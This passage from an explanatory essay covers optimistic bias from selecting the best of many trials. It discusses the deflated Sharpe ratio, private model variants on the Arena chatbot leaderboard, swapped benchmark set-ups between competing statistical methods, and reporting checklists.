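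SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))]

V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the trials, γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. The part in square brackets is another approximation to the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. For 50 trials it gives 2.28, close to the exact 2.25. The deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) then compares the observed ratio, SR, with this threshold:

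DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃ × SR + (γ₄ − 1) × SR² / 4) )

T is the number of returns, γ₃ measures how lopsided they are, and γ₄ measures how often extreme values occur. Φ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, and analysts usually look for at least 0.95. A value near 0.5 means the strategy did about as well as the best of N worthless strategies would do by luck.

*Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets (2019)* gives a case with 179 monthly returns. The strategy's observed ratio was 0.09 per month, slightly below the threshold of 0.11 that luck alone would predict. With ratios this small, the denominator is close to 1, so the calculation is Φ(−0.02 × √178), or about 0.40.

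That threshold depends heavily on how the researchers counted their trials. They had run 2,304, but many were near-copies, so they grouped similar ones into nine clusters and used N = 9. With N = 2,304 and the same variance, the threshold would be about 0.25 and the DSR about 0.02. The strategy fails either way, but a better one could pass with N = 9 and fail with N = 2,304.

A short test period makes the threshold very hard to beat. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late (2026)* counted 545 trials and had 139 days of test data, which gave a threshold of 0.26 per day, or about 4 per year. None of the strategies came close. Tripling the number of trials would raise the threshold only to about 0.29 per day. *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure (2026)* reports a DSR of 0.423 for the best of 901 versions of a strategy that trades PepsiCo shares against Coca-Cola shares, so its apparent profit could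 also be luck.

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues advise testing no more than 45 variations of a strategy on five years of daily data. By the formula above, the best of 45 independent, worthless strategies would have an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1 over five years, which many investors would consider good.

Both methods need information that machine-learning researchers seldom publish. The Reality Check requires every variant's result on every case, including the failures. The DSR requires the number of trials and the spread of their scores. Bailey and colleagues note that finance papers typically omit the number of trials too. *The worst of both worlds*, by Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues, describes machine-learning results that outsiders can't reproduce because not even the tuning parameters and random seeds are available, let alone the rejected attempts.

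An automated search can supply the number of trials, N. In *What survives honest evaluation? (2026)*, a language model designs trading strategies, and the researchers take N from a log of all its candidates.

### Private entries on a chatbot leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public leaderboard for language models. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores. On the usual scale for such scores, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests.

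In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues found that some companies tested many private variants on the site and published only the score of the one they chose. They sampled contests between January and March 2025 and identified 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on the site's leaderboard for models that read images. They found none from academic laboratories.

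*The Leaderboard Illusion* simulates the effect of publishing only the best score from several variants, but its figures for the gain don't match. One passage puts it at about 100 points with 10 variants, and another at about 50 points with 20. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* fairly objects that the researchers arbitrarily chose the spread of the simulated scores, which determines the gain. Some of the simulated gain also comes from finding variants that are really better, and that part isn't bias if the company releases the variant whose score it published.

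Singh and colleagues also tried entering a model more than once on LMArena itself. Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. LMArena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but someone who enters a model twice and keeps the higher score benefits from that noise. With margins of about 21 points, this would raise the reported score by about 6 points on average.

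The operators estimate that a company gains about 11 points from 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each. A rough calculation for 50 equally good models gives about 14, so the estimate is plausible. Eleven points corresponds to winning about 51.6% of contests instead of 50%, which is a small advantage but could still change the order of closely ranked models.

LMArena adds that this bias quickly disappears as new votes arrive. But if the site pools old and new votes, the bias takes 3,000 new votes to fall by half and 27,000 to fall to a tenth of its original size. It would disappear at once if the score used only votes cast after the company had made its choice. The site can do this, since Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that it recalculated the scores of Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards in July 2026 from votes cast on or after July 1.

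Private testing can also give a company prompts to train on. Singh and colleagues trained a small model on data that was either 0% or 70% Arena conversations. With the Arena data, its win rate against another model on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts from the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on a general knowledge test fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena points out that a language model judged the ArenaHard answers, so the result may not carry over to human votes. If it does, adjusting for the number of variants tested wouldn't correct for this gain, because the model has really improved, but mainly on the kind of prompts the site's visitors write.

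Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and the site's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*).

The operators have since changed some of the rules. In April 2025, they said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was customized for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025), and they added the publicly available version. Since September 2025, if they tested a model anonymously before release, they have marked its score as "preliminary" until the model has enough new votes. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on April 30, 2026, also requires a company that gets a score shortly before release to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model.

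Singh and colleagues wanted the site to go further by permanently publishing every private score and limiting each company to a small number of variants at a time, such as three. The 2026 rules require neither. Companies may test multiple variants, subject to the site's capacity. They receive the results privately and can withdraw a variant during testing, so leaderboard readers still can't tell whether a score is the best of two variants or the best of 27.

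### Testing each method on the other's benchmark

Researchers who propose a method also choose the data sets, the competing methods and the measure of success. These choices can favour their method even if they tried only one configuration. To investigate this, Nießl and colleagues took two methods for the same task and tested each in the set-up that the other's developers had used. The experiment also appears in Sauer (2025), *Optimistic bias in the evaluation of statistical methods*, a doctoral thesis on why new methods often do worse in later studies.

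The first task was to divide cancer patients into groups using several kinds of molecular data, and the two methods were PINSPlus and NEMO. PINSPlus's developers had tested it on 34 data sets, and the groups it found differed significantly in survival in 25 of them. In 21 of those, it had the strongest result of all the methods compared. On NEMO's ten data sets, with NEMO's competitors and measures, PINSPlus was among the three worst methods by the number of data sets with a significant difference in survival. NEMO remained the best method when compared with PINSPlus's competitors on the 34 data sets, although it found significant differences in only 16 of them, fewer than PINSPlus had.

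The ten cancer types in NEMO's set-up were also among PINSPlus's 34, and PINSPlus had found significant differences in nine of the ten. The two teams started with the same public source but prepared the data differently, which Nießl's group thinks explains most of the change in results.

The second task was to find genes whose activity differs between two conditions, using simulated data. SFMEB had the highest median AUC in 13 of its 15 original settings but the lowest in 17 of the 24 settings from the other set-up. The other method, MBCdeg, did worse than every competitor in 10 of SFMEB's 15 settings.

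Three of the four methods therefore did worse in the other set-up, mainly because of the data sets. Four methods are too few for a general estimate, and Nießl and colleagues don't accuse the developers of choosing favourable tests. A method can also do worse because new users know it less well, or because the new data differ from the data it was meant for. NEMO, the exception, was evaluated in a set-up that its developers had already used to compare existing methods, so they had less freedom to tailor the test to NEMO.

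A large test set is therefore not enough to show that one method is generally better than another. Adding a thousand patients from the same source would make the score more precise, but it wouldn't show how well the method works elsewhere. Results on data sets that other researchers chose before the method existed are better evidence.

### What researchers have to report

Reporting standards now cover some of this information. In 2020 the language-processing conference EMNLP introduced a checklist for reporting the number of search trials, the range of each tuning parameter and the rule for choosing the winner. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, asks authors in its 2025 checklist how they chose their tuning parameters and whether the whole project used more computing than the reported experiments, for example in failed attempts. In medicine, the 2024 TRIPOD+AI guideline calls for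 a description of all the steps in building a prediction model, including tuning.

A paper can satisfy the NeurIPS and TRIPOD+AI items without giving the total number of attempts. Even the number of trials reported for EMNLP may cover only the automated search, not the outlier rules or features that someone tried by hand. Total computing time isn't a substitute, because one long training run can take as much time as hundreds of short ones.

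The table shows what a reader can do with different amounts of information, assuming the researchers chose the variant that scored best on the reported data and didn't use earlier scores to design later variants.

| What the researchers publish | What the reader can calculate |
|---|---|
| The winner's accuracy and the number of test cases | An ordinary margin of error, which ignores the search |
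| The number of attempts as well | A Šidák-adjusted lower bound, and the gain from luck for a range of correlations |
| The predictions of a few typical variants as well | A rough correlation, and so a narrower range |
| Every variant's prediction for every case | The Reality Check, or a bootstrap correction of the winner's score |

Saving every prediction takes little storage. The predictions of 50 variants on 1,000 cases fit in a table of 50,000 entries, which is a smaller file than many of the figures in a typical paper. Researchers who can't share the predictions, for example because of patient privacy, can run the Reality Check themselves and publish the p-value with the number of variants they included.
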